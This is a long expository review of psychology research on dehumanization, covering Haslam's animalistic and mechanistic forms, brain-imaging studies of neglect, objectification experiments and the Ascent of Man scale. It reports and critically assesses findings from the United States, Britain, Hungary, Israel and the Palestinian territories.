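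In-Mind adds that people associate the police with robots and children with animals. Small children do have less self-control than adults, so that association need not be unfair. Associating traditional peoples with animals is harder to excuse in this way. Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010), in *Afterimages of savages*, found that participants linked traditional peoples with animals and children more readily than they did people from industrialized societies, and credited traditional peoples with fewer uniquely human attributes. Haslam's account of the animalistic form predicts this combination of bestial and childlike. But as Kteily and colleagues note, Saminaden's team doubted that participants consciously shared the beliefs of colonial explorers.

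### Australians and Chinese

If humanness has two senses, people could rate another group above their own on one and below it on the other. Bain, Park and colleagues (2009), in *Attributing human uniqueness and human nature to cultural groups*, found this pattern among Anglo-Australians. In their first study, 200 Anglo-Australian and ethnic Chinese participants judged how much various traits and values applied to Australians and to Chinese people. In the second, 151 participants did the same with emotions. Participants also rated how uniquely human each characteristic was and how much it belonged to human nature.

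In both studies, the Anglo-Australians credited Chinese people with less human nature than Australians but more human uniqueness. The Chinese participants credited Australians with less human uniqueness, while their attributions of human nature varied between traits, values and emotions. A third study used an implicit method with 54 participants and found similar results.

Infrahumanization theory predicts that people reserve uniquely human emotions for their own group, but the Anglo-Australians did the reverse. A researcher who measured only human uniqueness, and not human nature, would have concluded that they thought Chinese people more human than themselves.

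The ratings might also only repeat a stereotype. Andrighetto, Baldissarri and colleagues (2014), in *Human-itarian aid?*, trace the Australian result to a stereotype of Chinese people as intelligent and self-controlled but lacking warmth. Psychologists describe stereotypes by how warm and how competent they make a group seem. In-Mind acknowledges that human nature overlaps with warmth and human uniqueness with competence, but maintains that its two dimensions can't be reduced to those. The dimensions do include other traits, since curiosity is not a kind of warmth and politeness is not a kind of competence. But when the stereotype is "clever but cold", the dehumanization and stereotype accounts predict much the same ratings.

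### Strangers, patients and objects

Infrahumanization does not seem to occur between individuals, since Canarians attributed no more secondary emotions to themselves than to their group. But undergraduates in the 2005 studies attributed more human nature traits, such as warmth and emotionality, to themselves than to the average student, though not more uniquely human traits, such as refinement.

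In-Mind reports that the bias was stronger for undesirable traits, so ordinary vanity does not explain it. People seem to regard their own faults, but not other people's, as human failings. An innocent explanation is that people know their own emotions directly and have to guess at everyone else's. Haslam accepts that familiarity affects how much human nature people attribute to others, although researchers had found no such effect for secondary emotions. A low human nature rating may therefore mean only that the respondent doesn't know the person well.

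The complaint about the hospital also fits the mechanistic form. Critics of modern medicine whom Haslam reviews object that it standardizes care, trusts instruments over the patient's own account and treats the patient as a passive body. This can happen to patients who don't belong to an outgroup and whom no one dislikes. The critics say such care lacks warmth, individuality and respect for the patient's will, which fall under human nature. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz similarly accused his own profession of treating people as defective machines. Critics of standardized testing complain that it is rigid and impersonal, and people say much the same of bureaucracies that treat applicants as interchangeable.

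The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of objectification also fits. In her account, objectification includes treating people as tools or property, as inert, as interchangeable with others of their type, and as having feelings that one can ignore. Vaes and colleagues describe an experiment that looked for signs of objectification in brain activity. Participants saw a series of pictures of scantily dressed men or women, occasionally interrupted by doll-like figures modelled on them. The researchers recorded the P300, an electrical response that grows when a picture stands out from the rest. The dolls produced a smaller increase among pictures of women than among pictures of men, which suggests that participants distinguished the women from dolls less sharply. The difference disappeared when the people in the pictures were not sexualized.

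This contrasts with the general stereotype of women. In-Mind reports that both men and women attribute more human nature traits to women than to men. Objectification therefore seems to depend on how a woman appears in a particular setting, so a questionnaire about women in general would miss it.

Haslam's examples from medicine and education mostly concern how institutions treat people. A doctor who works through a checklist may know that the patient is frightened. The model explains why the patient would call this treatment dehumanizing, but researchers would have to measure separately whether the doctor sees her as less human.

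### Helping after an earthquake

Andrighetto and colleagues tested whether both forms of dehumanization are associated with weaker moral concern. They needed one outgroup that Italians would liken to animals and another they would liken to machines, so they chose Haitians and Japanese people, who had both recently suffered earthquakes. In a preliminary study, 54 Italians rated from 1 to 7 how typical 14 uniquely human and 14 human nature traits were of each nation. The two sets of traits were equally favourable. Participants rated the uniquely human traits as more typical of Japanese people (4.76) than of Haitians (3.52), and the human nature traits as more typical of Haitians (4.25) than of Japanese people (3.49). Both differences were large by the usual standards.

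The main study took place in April 2012, about two years after the earthquake in Haiti and one year after the one in Japan. Ninety students, 77 of them women, answered questions about either Haiti or Japan. They rated how much they agreed with animalistic statements, such as that some aspects of Haitian life are typical of a backward culture, and with mechanistic ones, such as that Haitians are cold. They also rated how positively they felt about the nation. A week later, they read a short text about the earthquake, then reported how moved they were by the victims' situation and whether they would help, for example by signing a petition.

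| | Haitians | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Animalistic dehumanization (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.76 |
| Mechanistic dehumanization (1–7) | 2.94 | 4.17 |
| Positive feeling (1–100) | 58.70 | 61.25 |
| Empathy (1–7) | 4.60 | 3.95 |
| Willingness to help (1–7) | 4.29 | 3.45 |
| Change in willingness per point of animalistic dehumanization | −0.40 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Change in willingness per point of mechanistic dehumanization | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.55 |

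The last two rows show how much willingness to help changes with each one-point increase in one form of dehumanization, holding the other form and positive feeling constant. Participants who saw Haitians as more animal-like were less willing to help them, and those who saw Japanese people as more machine-like were less willing to help them. In both cases, lower empathy statistically accounted for much of the relationship. Once the analysis included dehumanization, how positively participants felt about the nation did not predict their willingness to help.

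Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that only the kind of humanness a group seems to lack affects helping. The evidence is weaker than the pattern of significant and non-significant results suggests. For the Japanese, the coefficients of −0.55 and −0.18 had standard errors of 0.23 and 0.21, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The researchers also counted agreement that the Japanese are rational as mechanistic dehumanization, even though it credits them with a uniquely human trait.

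Participants may have been less willing to help Japan simply because it is much richer than Haiti. This would explain the difference between the two nations, but not the differences among people who answered about the same nation. The study was also correlational. The researchers found no support for the reverse model, in which low empathy leads to dehumanization and so to less willingness to help, but their test cannot establish which came first. They recommend experiments with fictitious groups to settle the matter.

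### Punishment and apology

Most earlier research on the consequences of dehumanization had looked at the animalistic form. Leidner, Castano and Ginges (2013), in *Dehumanization, Retributive and Restorative Justice, and Aggressive Versus Diplomatic Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, studied one aspect of the mechanistic form in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They measured perceived sentience, the emotional depth that people attribute to the other side, along with support for retributive justice, which aims at punishment, and for restorative justice, which emphasizes shared values and forgiveness.

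Palestinians who attributed more emotional depth to Israelis favoured retribution less and restoration more. These views of justice were in turn associated with greater support for negotiation rather than political violence. A second study, with Jewish Israelis, only partly replicated the findings.

The Palestinian result extends the mechanistic form to violent conflict, but it does not fit indifference, the typical emotion in Haslam's table. People who are indifferent to an enemy have no obvious reason to want him punished. Seeing others as unfeeling may lead to indifference in a hospital and to something closer to anger in a war, where the unfeeling person has harmed the perceiver. Andrighetto and colleagues cite earlier research consistent with this, in which people who seemed to lack human nature were judged less worthy of protection and were more likely to be blamed.

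Jin, Park and Park (2022), in *Apology and Its Acceptance*, propose that victims and perpetrators dehumanize each other differently. Victims may see the perpetrators as machines without feeling, while perpetrators can ease their guilt by seeing the victims as uncivilized. To test the claim about victims, they gave 120 Korean undergraduates one of three articles. One reported that Japan had apologized for the sexual slavery of Korean women during the Second World War, another that it had refused to apologize, and the third was about Japan's climate.

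On a seven-point scale, the students' average rating of Japanese people's human nature was 4.46 after the apology, 3.82 after the refusal and 4.61 after the climate article. The gap between apology and refusal is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. It seems to come from the refusal lowering ratings, since the apology did not raise them above those for the climate article. Students who attributed more human nature to the Japanese expected better future relations, but the articles did not significantly affect their willingness to forgive Japan or to help it after a disaster. In a second experiment, 209 Japanese undergraduates attributed more human uniqueness to Koreans after reading that Koreans had accepted an apology than after reading that they had rejected it.

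The two senses were less separate than the theory implies. Compared with the climate article, the refusal also lowered the Korean students' ratings of Japanese people's human uniqueness, and their ratings on the two senses correlated at 0.52. Jin and colleagues had to discard all their trait ratings because the items on each scale were not consistent with one another. In the Italian study, the two forms of dehumanization correlated at 0.41 for Haitians and 0.18 for Japanese people. These results do not contradict the 2005 finding that a uniquely human trait is not necessarily part of human nature. But a person who thinks badly of a group may well rate it lower on both kinds of trait.

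### Comparison with agency and experience

In-Mind describes Haslam's two senses as very similar to the two dimensions of mind perception. Agency (planning and acting) resembles human uniqueness, and experience (feeling) resembles human nature. Respondents in the 2007 survey rated animals higher in experience and the robot Kismet higher in agency, so an animal-like person should seem low in agency, and a machine-like person low in experience. The findings on blame fit too, since someone who plans well and feels little has less claim to protection but can still be blamed.

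The two theories don't match exactly, partly because they use the word "agency" differently. Haslam lists individual agency under human nature and uses it to mean that people act from their own will, not merely because something causes them to. A clerk who applies every rule correctly but never asks why has a lot of agency in the survey's sense and very little in Haslam's.

The two schemes also classify secondary emotions differently. Remorse is a feeling, so it should belong with experience, but Haslam puts it under human uniqueness because people think only humans have it. Infrahumanization is therefore a form of likening people to animals in Haslam's scheme, but looks like a partial denial of experience in the other.

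For moral concern, the most important difference is that Haslam's model is mainly about character, whereas the survey covered basic capacities such as pain and hunger. Someone who thinks businesspeople are cold does not think a broken leg would hurt them less. A low rating for human nature is therefore weaker evidence that the rater has stopped seeing someone as able to suffer than a low rating for experience would be.

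## Do people sometimes ignore another person's mind altogether?

When researchers ask people to rate someone's emotions, traits or capacities, respondents have to think about what that person is like. They might not do so in daily life, when nobody asks. In Social Science Space's *Seeing Others as Fully Human* (2015), the psychologist Lasana Harris gives the example of a lender who approves a subprime mortgage, a loan to someone who may well be unable to repay it. Harris argues that the lender can do this only by ignoring the distress the buyer will feel on losing the home and concentrating on the commission. The lender need not dislike the buyer, and would probably agree, if asked, that buyers have feelings.

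### Neglect without hostility

The psychologist Juliana Schroeder defines dehumanizing someone as believing that their capacities to act and feel are deficient. The perceiver has reached a conclusion about the other person, which denies them a full mind. *Why Economic, Health, Legal, and Immigration Policy Should Consider Dehumanization* uses "dehumanized perception" for a failure to think spontaneously about other people's minds. Here the perceiver neglects the other person's mind and so reaches no conclusion about it. In *Overlooking others*, Waytz and Schroeder (2015) call the first dehumanization by commission and the second dehumanization by omission.

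People can ignore a stranger's mind without hostility and without any belief about how human the stranger is. To believe that a stranger's feelings are shallow, they must already have considered those feelings. Commuters pass hundreds of people they have nothing against without wondering what any of them is thinking. Working out what someone thinks takes attention, and people may not bother unless they have a reason. Susan Fiske, a psychologist at Princeton, suggested in the programme of a neuroscience conference, SANS (2009), that homeless people seem to offer other people nothing of value, so other people see no need to work out what each one is like.

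Harris's clearest example of ignoring people's minds without hostility is the fantasy sports league, in which people "buy" real athletes for imaginary teams. Buyers presumably don't hate the athletes they choose. Social Science Space reports that brain regions involved in thinking about people become less active during these purchases. Harris thinks this happens because buyers set the athletes' minds aside to calculate what their performance is worth.

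### Homeless people and drug users in the scanner

The best-known evidence for neglect comes from a brain-imaging experiment at Princeton. *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (Harris and Fiske, 2006) starts from a theory that sorts stereotypes by warmth and competence and predicts a typical emotion for each combination. Harris and Fiske expected people to dehumanize only groups that seem neither warm nor competent, which tend to arouse disgust.

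Ten students looked at 48 photographs of people from eight groups. They saw each photograph for six seconds, then chose which of four emotions it aroused. Meanwhile, a scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity in each part of the brain. Another 12 students did the same with photographs of objects that arouse the same emotions. In a preliminary study, 254 students had rated the candidate pictures, and the researchers kept those that clearly aroused the intended emotion.

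The researchers focused mainly on the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead. Many earlier studies had found it more active when people think about a person than about an object. The last column of the table gives the strongest response in the part of this area that pride, envy and pity photographs all activated. It is a t value, which is higher when the response is larger and more consistent across participants.

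| Emotion | Stereotype | Groups | Objects | Response to groups (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Warm, competent | Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | Space shuttle, university tiger statue | 3.96 |
| Envy | Cold, competent | Rich people, business professionals | Stack of money, sports car | 4.27 |
| Pity | Warm, incompetent | Elderly people, disabled people | Cemetery, collapsed building | 3.55 |
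| Disgust | Cold, incompetent | Homeless people, drug addicts | Overflowing toilet, vomit | 2.79 |

Among the groups of people shown, only homeless people and drug users failed to produce a statistically significant response in the medial prefrontal cortex. Their photographs did activate the insula and the amygdala, which often respond to disgusting or frightening things. Disgusting objects also produced no significant response in the medial prefrontal cortex. The money and the sports car were the only objects that did, and the response was small. Students said afterwards that they had envied the owner, so even here they seem to have been thinking about a person.

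The response to homeless people and drug users was weaker than the others but not absent. Its t value was 2.79, below the 3.25 or so needed to pass Harris and Fiske's strict 1 percent threshold with ten participants, but enough to pass at the more usual 5 percent. The comparison also favoured the other groups, because the researchers had picked out this part of the brain by its response to them. The researchers had not predicted that anyone would dehumanize elderly and disabled people, whom people tend to pity. Yet the response to them, though significant compared with a blank screen, was no greater than the average for the other groups.

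### Asking what someone likes to eat

If people merely neglect the minds of homeless people, a question that draws attention to those minds should reduce the neglect. Harris and Fiske (2007), in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, had participants either estimate the age of the person in a photograph or judge what food that person would like. The food question directs attention to the person's own tastes, while age can be estimated from the face.

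The medial prefrontal cortex again responded less to groups that arouse disgust, such as homeless people, but it was more active when participants judged a person's food preferences than when they estimated the person's age. This fits neglect better than a fixed belief that such people have no inner life, because participants could consider someone's tastes when the task required it. However, judging preferences involved a different part of the medial prefrontal cortex for these groups than for groups that arouse pity, envy or pride. Participants may therefore have thought about homeless people differently even when considering their preferences.

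An earlier experiment used a similar question with White Americans looking at Black faces. The faces activated the amygdala when participants were under time pressure. *How clinicians make (or avoid) moral judgments of patients* reports that this response disappeared when participants guessed whether the person liked a particular vegetable, and also when they looked for a dot on the face, a task that has nothing to do with anyone's mind. A change in amygdala activity is therefore poor evidence that people have started thinking about someone's mind.

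### What a weak response can show

A weak response shows that participants ignored a mind only if people cannot think about a mind without strong activity in this region, and if nothing else would weaken the response. Either assumption could be wrong. Harris and Fiske note that the medial prefrontal cortex is involved in more than social thinking, and that it also responds when people think about themselves. Princeton students may find it easier to relate an Olympic athlete's life to their own than a homeless person's, which could also explain a weaker response to the homeless person.

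HealthDay's *Brain Scans Get at Roots of Prejudice* describes a study in which participants thought about a Christian conservative, who was unlike them. One part of the medial prefrontal cortex became less active, while the upper part became more active. The participants were still thinking about a person, but someone who had measured only the less active part might have concluded that they had stopped.

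The 2006 study is also very small, and later research has not settled what the region does. In *The good, the bad, and the in-between*, Delplanque and Van Overwalle (2026) scanned 30 Belgian students as they read sentences about soldiers, welfare recipients, the rich and the poor. They looked for places where brain activity falls when the same group comes up twice in a row, which would suggest that the brain stores a stable representation of that group. Following Harris and Fiske, they expected to find this in the medial prefrontal cortex for every group except welfare recipients, whom students had rated as neither warm nor competent, but they did not find it there for any group. The clearest pattern was in a region towards the back of the brain, and only for the rich and the poor. The study measured something different from the 2006 study, so it was not a replication, and with 15 students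 per pair of groups it could detect only large effects.

Vaes and colleagues propose a model in which people are unlikely to ignore another person's mind completely. They distinguish detecting a mind from attributing capacities to it. Detection is all or nothing, and a human face normally triggers it while a coffee cup does not. People then attribute thoughts and feelings by degrees, depending on what they see, already believe and want. In this model, people can dehumanize someone only after they have detected a mind. A student looking at a photograph of a homeless man would know that the man has a mind but might give it little further thought.

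### Having enough company

Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley suggested that people may think about other minds partly because they want company, so someone whose need for company is satisfied takes less interest in strangers. The idea came from earlier research by Epley and others, who had found that lonely people are more inclined to attribute human qualities to objects. In The Daily Northwestern's *Q&A with Kellogg Prof. Adam Waytz* (2011), Waytz said that they inverted this finding to predict that people who feel well connected would dehumanize others more.

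*Social Connection Enables Dehumanization* (2012) reports four experiments, which Kellogg School of Management's *The connection disconnection* (2011) summarizes. In three of them, participants who had thought about someone close to them were compared with a control group who had not. They attributed fewer humanlike mental states or characteristics to people outside their circle, or found it more acceptable to treat others like animals.

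In the fourth experiment, participants sat in a room with either a friend or a stranger. They looked at photographs of 11 men, described as detainees who had helped plot the attacks of September 11, 2001, and said how acceptable they found methods such as waterboarding and electric shocks. Participants who were with a friend dehumanized the detainees more and were more willing to endorse harming them. Hostility toward the detainees, which most participants probably already felt, does not explain the difference by itself, because it should have been equally common in both groups. The friend may have had some other effect, though, such as making participants speak more freely about torture than they would beside a stranger.

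The lower ratings participants gave when asked about outsiders' minds could equally reflect denial, so the experiments don't establish that participants had stopped thinking about those minds. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the loneliness study that inspired the experiments. Their paper, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, was a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. They did not find enough evidence that lonelier people attribute more human qualities to objects. This weakens the reasoning behind Waytz and Epley's prediction, although it doesn't test the prediction itself.

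### Looking at the body

People can also overlook someone's mind because they are attending to something else, such as the person's body. Critics of pornography have long argued that attention to a person's body makes viewers see that person as an object. Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011), in *More Than a Body*, tested this using agency and experience, the two dimensions from the 2007 survey. Participants saw a photograph of a person and rated that person's mental capacities from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the same as an average person's.

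| Photographs compared | Participants | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only, then face and upper body | 159 | 3.23 → 2.90 | 3.38 → 3.65 |
| Clothed, then naked | 527 | 3.26 → 2.92 | 3.18 → 3.28 |
| Clothed, then in a sexual pose | 66, including a third group who saw her naked | 2.92 → 2.58 | 2.91 → 3.45 |

Each participant saw only one photograph. Showing more of the body made people seem less capable of self-control and planning (agency), but more capable of feelings such as pleasure, desire and pain (experience). The first two comparisons used both men and women, and the third used one woman. In another experiment, 28 participants saw only women's faces and judged each woman on either her attractiveness or her professionalism. A woman seemed to have less agency and more experience when they had judged her attractiveness, so a change of attention could produce the effect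 without showing more of the body.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single scale from person to object. On such a scale, a person seen as more like an object should seem less able to plan and less able to feel, because objects do neither. In these experiments, people seemed less able to plan but more able to feel. Gray and colleagues conclude that participants saw the people in the photographs more as animals than as objects, which is closer to Haslam's animalistic form of dehumanization than to his mechanistic one.

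This is compatible with Tzelios and colleagues' finding that a single dimension fits ratings of beings from bacteria to the United Nations. Adults differ so much from bacteria in both planning and feeling that the difference can hide a small shift between two photographs of the same person, in which planning and feeling move in opposite directions.

Participants attributed less mind overall to the people in the naked portraits, because the loss of agency was larger than the gain in experience. Gray and colleagues' term for the effect, a "redistribution" of mind, is therefore not quite right for those portraits. The experience scores were also rough, because participants' answers about different feelings did not agree closely. In 2021, Feldman and Ivard reported replicating all the findings. FORRT's replication atlas, a record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists no other attempt.

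Other researchers have found that attention to the body lowers perceived experience too. Gray and colleagues suggest that hostility explains the difference. They cite a scanning study by Cikara and colleagues in which pictures of sexualized women produced less activity in brain regions involved in thinking about minds, but only among men with hostile sexist attitudes. Neglect may still be possible without hostility.

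Vaes and colleagues also cite research on upside-down photographs. Turning a photograph upside down usually makes a person harder to recognize but makes little difference to recognizing an object. In some studies it also made little difference to recognizing sexualized women, as if viewers were processing them as objects. But *Measuring objectification through the inversion paradigm* found that other influences on this effect varied greatly between studies, and that it depended on which photographs the researchers used.

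### Shocks and bullying

Gray and colleagues' last experiment measured what people did. Participants chose tasks for a male partner in another room, and on 40 occasions one of the options was an uncomfortable electric shock. Participants had felt the shock themselves, and the experimenters had told them to give as many as they thought would be safe. The partner was working with the experimenters and received no shocks. Participants who had seen a photograph of him in a shirt chose the shock 13.7 times on average, compared with 8.0 times for those who had seen him shirtless. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked him.

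Participants spared the man more when his chest was bare. One would expect this if he seemed more sensitive to pain, but not if he seemed like an object. However, the analysis included only 35 people, and the experiment did not measure how much pain they thought he could feel. Attention to the body also does not reliably protect people. Loughnan and colleagues found the opposite effect in a study of women, where participants were more willing to give painful tablets to those who were sexualized.

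A recent study came closer to measuring neglect, because it recorded what children mentioned without prompting. In *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children*, Hui and Kung (2025) told 472 children in Hong Kong, aged 5 to 12, about four imaginary classmates. One was Siu Hin, a boy who likes dolls and kitchen sets and plays with girls. Children aged 9 to 12 mentioned fewer and less varied mental states for classmates like him than for those who followed gender norms. They may have been ignoring his thoughts, or they may just have found his toys more remarkable.

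Hui and Kung also asked how inclined the children would be to bully each classmate. The 9- to 12-year-olds were more inclined to bully those who broke gender norms. Dehumanization partly accounted for this when measured by the children's open ratings of each classmate on a scale from insect to human, but not when measured by the number of mental states they mentioned.

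## What happens when people are asked outright how human a group is?

Researchers who count emotions or compare traits conceal what they are measuring, partly because they assume that few people would openly call a group less than human. The psychologists Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau, Adam Waytz and Sarah Cotterill doubted this. Football fans in Europe were throwing bananas at Black players, and in 2013 a founder of Hungary's ruling party had said that the Roma were animals and should not be allowed to exist. In 2015 the four published a measure of blatant dehumanization in which people say directly how human they think a group is.

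### The Ascent scale

The measure uses the Ascent of Man, the popular picture of evolution. Five silhouettes stand in a row, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours, through a figure carrying a spear, to an upright modern human. Below the picture is a list of groups, each with a slider that runs from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Respondents read that "some people seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals", then rate how evolved they consider the average member of each group to be. Kteily and colleagues used silhouettes without colour or detail so that respondents would not match dark skin or hair with the earlier figures.

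The score is the rating of the ingroup minus the rating of the outgroup. In the first study, 172 Americans gave Americans an average of 91.5 and Arabs an average of 80.9, so the score for Arabs was 10.6. Subtracting adjusts for people who rate every group high or every group low. The score also rises if someone rates their own group higher without changing their rating of the outgroup.

Ascent ratings were fairly stable. When 57 Americans rated Arabs again four months later, their two scores correlated at 0.60. The correlation was 0.46 for infrahumanization and close to zero for the denial of uniquely human traits.

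### Which groups people rated lowest

The 2015 paper contains seven studies, five with Americans, one with British participants and one with Hungarians. In the first, Americans rated Europeans, Australians and Japanese people about as highly as themselves. They rated Chinese people 3.1 points lower than themselves, South Koreans 4.7, Mexican immigrants 7.9, Arabs 10.6 and Muslims 14.0. The table shows the scores from some of the later studies. It also includes two surveys from the 2014 Gaza war, reported in *The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017), that used the same scale.

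| Participants | Group they rated | Average gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 Americans | Arabs | 10.6 | 0 |
| 128 British non-Muslims | Muslims | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| 906 Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 | 20 |
| 300 Americans | Members of ISIS | 37.0 | 29 |
| 521 Israelis | Palestinians | 39.8 | 40 |
| 354 Palestinians | Israelis | 37.0 | 35.5 |

A minority of respondents pulled down the averages in the first two rows, which is why the medians matter. At least half of the Americans placed Arabs no lower than Americans, while a quarter placed them 20 or more points lower, so the average doesn't mean that Americans in general see Arabs as slightly less evolved. In Hungary low ratings were much more widespread, and respondents placed the Roma at about 50 on average, halfway along the row of figures.

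### Support for hierarchy

Kteily and colleagues expected low ratings to come mainly from people who think some groups ought to rule others. Psychologists measure this attitude with a questionnaire on social dominance orientation. One half covers open domination, with items such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups", and the other covers milder opposition to equality. In the first study, Ascent scores correlated at 0.42 with the domination half and only 0.12 with the other. Across the next five studies, with 1,669 participants, the correlation with support for domination was 0.41 for the Ascent scale and 0.15 for infrahumanization. People's general level of empathy was unrelated to their Ascent scores.

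Part of the link comes from the picture itself, which ranks its figures from lowest to highest and so should appeal to people who like ranking groups. The link also seems to depend on a group's position. Among the Israelis in the 2014 survey, support for domination correlated with Ascent scores at 0.33. Among the Palestinians the correlation was −0.09, which was not significant, although they rated Israelis almost as low as Israelis rated them. People at the bottom of a hierarchy can evidently regard those at the top as less than human without favouring hierarchy.

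### Torture and retaliation

Four of the studies measured support for harsh counter-terrorism policies, including torture, waterboarding and bombing a whole country that harbours terrorists. The next table gives the standardized coefficient for the Ascent scale in each. A coefficient of 0.40 means people who differ by one standard deviation on the Ascent scale differ by 0.40 standard deviations in support for these policies, if they score alike on the other dehumanization measures. The last column gives the result when the researchers also controlled for prejudice or, in the Boston study, for how threatening participants found Arabs.

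| Participants | Group they rated | Coefficient | Still significant after the further control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 Americans, about six months after the Boston bombing | Arabs | 0.28 | No |
| 345 Americans, two weeks after the bombing | Arabs | 0.40 | Yes |
| 128 British non-Muslims, days after the Woolwich murder | Muslims | 0.55 | Yes |
| 300 Americans, winter 2014 | Members of ISIS | 0.28 | Yes |

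The highest coefficient in the Boston study was for revenge, at 0.51, and it remained significant after controlling for threat. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, adapted from a popular tweet, that Muslims had bombed Boston and that the planet should wipe out every one of them. Most rejected the statement, with an average answer of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the result depends largely on the few who did not.

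Ascent scores also predicted attitudes toward less violent policies. Americans who dehumanized Arabs more on the Ascent scale wanted to give them a smaller share of immigration visas (a coefficient of −0.40 in the first study that measured this). Hungarians who dehumanized the Roma more were more supportive of discrimination against them in schools, housing and jobs (0.35) and wanted to spend less on integrating them (−0.35). All of these results held after researchers controlled for prejudice. In Hungary, infrahumanization predicted the same attitudes more weakly (0.12 and −0.13).

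The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In one study, Americans divided a 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Those with higher Ascent scores for Arabs gave less to the drone victims, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for prejudice. In the ISIS study, participants advised on dividing a grant between building schools and libraries in Muslim communities in the United States and increasing police surveillance there. Those with higher Ascent scores for ISIS members recommended more money for surveillance, even after the researchers controlled for prejudice. Kteily and colleagues reason that education seems pointless to someone who thinks its recipients cannot be reasoned with. This is plausible, but the participants had rated ISIS members, and the money was for Muslim communities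 in general.

### After the Boston and Woolwich attacks

Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Kteily and colleagues had used the Ascent scale in two pilot studies about two months earlier, so they could compare ratings from before and after the attack. The average gap between ratings of Americans and Arabs was 10.8 points before the bombing, 15.6 points 11 to 16 days after it, and 10.1 points about six months later. Different people took part each time, apart from any chance overlap, so the changes are between samples. Infrahumanization did not change significantly.

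The increase came more from higher ratings of Americans than from lower ratings of Arabs. Many participants may have rated Americans higher out of solidarity with their own country, which doesn't deny anyone's humanity. But the more strongly participants had suspected Islamic terrorism, the lower they rated Arabs (a correlation of −0.33), and their suspicions were unrelated to their ratings of Americans. The bombing seems to have raised the score in both ways, but only the lower ratings of Arabs fit the term "dehumanization".

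In May 2013 two men murdered a British soldier, Lee Rigby, in Woolwich in south-east London, saying that they acted for Islam. Kteily and colleagues surveyed British non-Muslims two to five days later and found the 21-point gap in the first table. The people with the highest dehumanization scores were the most likely to treat the killers as representative of Islam. The study cannot show that the murder widened the gap, because the researchers had no earlier British ratings for comparison.

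### Israelis and Palestinians during the Gaza war

The groups that Americans, Britons and Hungarians rated lowest were mostly poorer or less powerful than their own. Bruneau and Kteily wanted to know whether people also openly dehumanize a group that dominates them. They might not, because members of disadvantaged groups often accept the hierarchy they live in, and people tend to stereotype high-status groups as intelligent and sophisticated.

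In August 2014, Bruneau and Kteily surveyed Israelis through an online panel and Palestinians in the West Bank through a text-message employment service. Both groups considered Israel more powerful. Israelis placed Palestinians at 41 on average, and Palestinians placed Israelis at 45, so each group put the other nearer to the four-legged ancestor than to the modern human. Bruneau and Kteily suggest that high status doesn't protect a group from being dehumanized when others see it as brutal. Palestinians who considered Israel an advanced country could still see its conduct in the war as savage.

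One question in the survey of Israelis described a wounded soldier whose comrades could save him only by firing a mortar shell into a crowded neighbourhood in Gaza. Participants chose the largest number of Palestinian civilian deaths they would accept, from 0 to 1,000. The average was 575, and half chose 1,000. Israelis with higher Ascent scores accepted more deaths (a coefficient of 0.12) and more strongly supported collective aggression, such as bombing schools and hospitals while Hamas fired rockets (0.24). They were also less willing to negotiate or make concessions. The analysis controlled for political conservatism, support for domination, perceived power, age, gender and education.

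Palestinians who dehumanized Israelis more on the Ascent scale tended to trust them less, have less hope of peace, be less willing to negotiate (−0.27) and show a larger gap between their compassion for Palestinian and for Israeli suffering (0.21). Bruneau and Kteily conclude that dehumanization was linked in both groups to attitudes such as support for collective violence, but they report no measure of that support among Palestinians. The closest measure was a dilemma about whether to save one Palestinian man or four Israeli children, and Ascent scores did not predict the answers.

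Neither survey controlled for dislike, so it is unclear whether Ascent scores would have predicted anything in Gaza that hatred of the enemy did not. Hostile feeling was one of the outcomes the researchers were trying to predict, and it correlated with Ascent scores at 0.47 among Israelis and 0.33 among Palestinians. The samples were also not representative of either population.

### Literal belief, metaphor or insult

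A respondent who rates Palestinians at 41 might believe that they are biologically less evolved, might be using the rating as a metaphor for some other belief about them, or might simply be insulting them. The designers of the scale favor the metaphorical reading. In *Denying Humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) write that people probably use the picture to express the view that some groups are superior in the ways that separate humans from animals, such as morality, civilization and mental capacity. They do not think that respondents are making claims about anyone's genes.

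Ratings from their own study support this. On a 0-to-20 version of the scale, 24 adults in the Boston area gave toddlers an average of 11.4 and robots 11.0. Toddlers are as much a product of human evolution as their parents, and robots did not evolve at all, so participants must have been judging something other than biology, perhaps maturity or intelligence. However, the researchers had introduced the scales as metaphorical, which may have encouraged such answers.

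In the ISIS study, participants also rated Americans and ISIS members on 17 descriptions, which gives a better idea of what the metaphor expresses. Ascent scores were highest among people who saw ISIS members as comparatively immature and irresponsible (a correlation of 0.43 in size), irrational (0.41) and backward (0.39). The links were weaker for lacking warmth and emotion (0.22) and absent for being passive (0.06). In Haslam's terms, people who give a group a low rating are mainly denying its human uniqueness. The rating is little indication of whether they think the group can suffer, since a person who considers an enemy backward and irrational may be well aware that the enemy feels pain.

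In their Gaza study, Bruneau and Kteily asked how "evolved and civilized" each group was, but someone can call an army's conduct uncivilized without doubting that its soldiers are human. David Livingstone Smith holds that dehumanizers attribute a subhuman essence to their victims, so he would presumably not count such an answer as dehumanization. Psychologists who treat humanness as a matter of degree can count it, but they are then measuring something milder than the belief that the Roma or Palestinians are animals.

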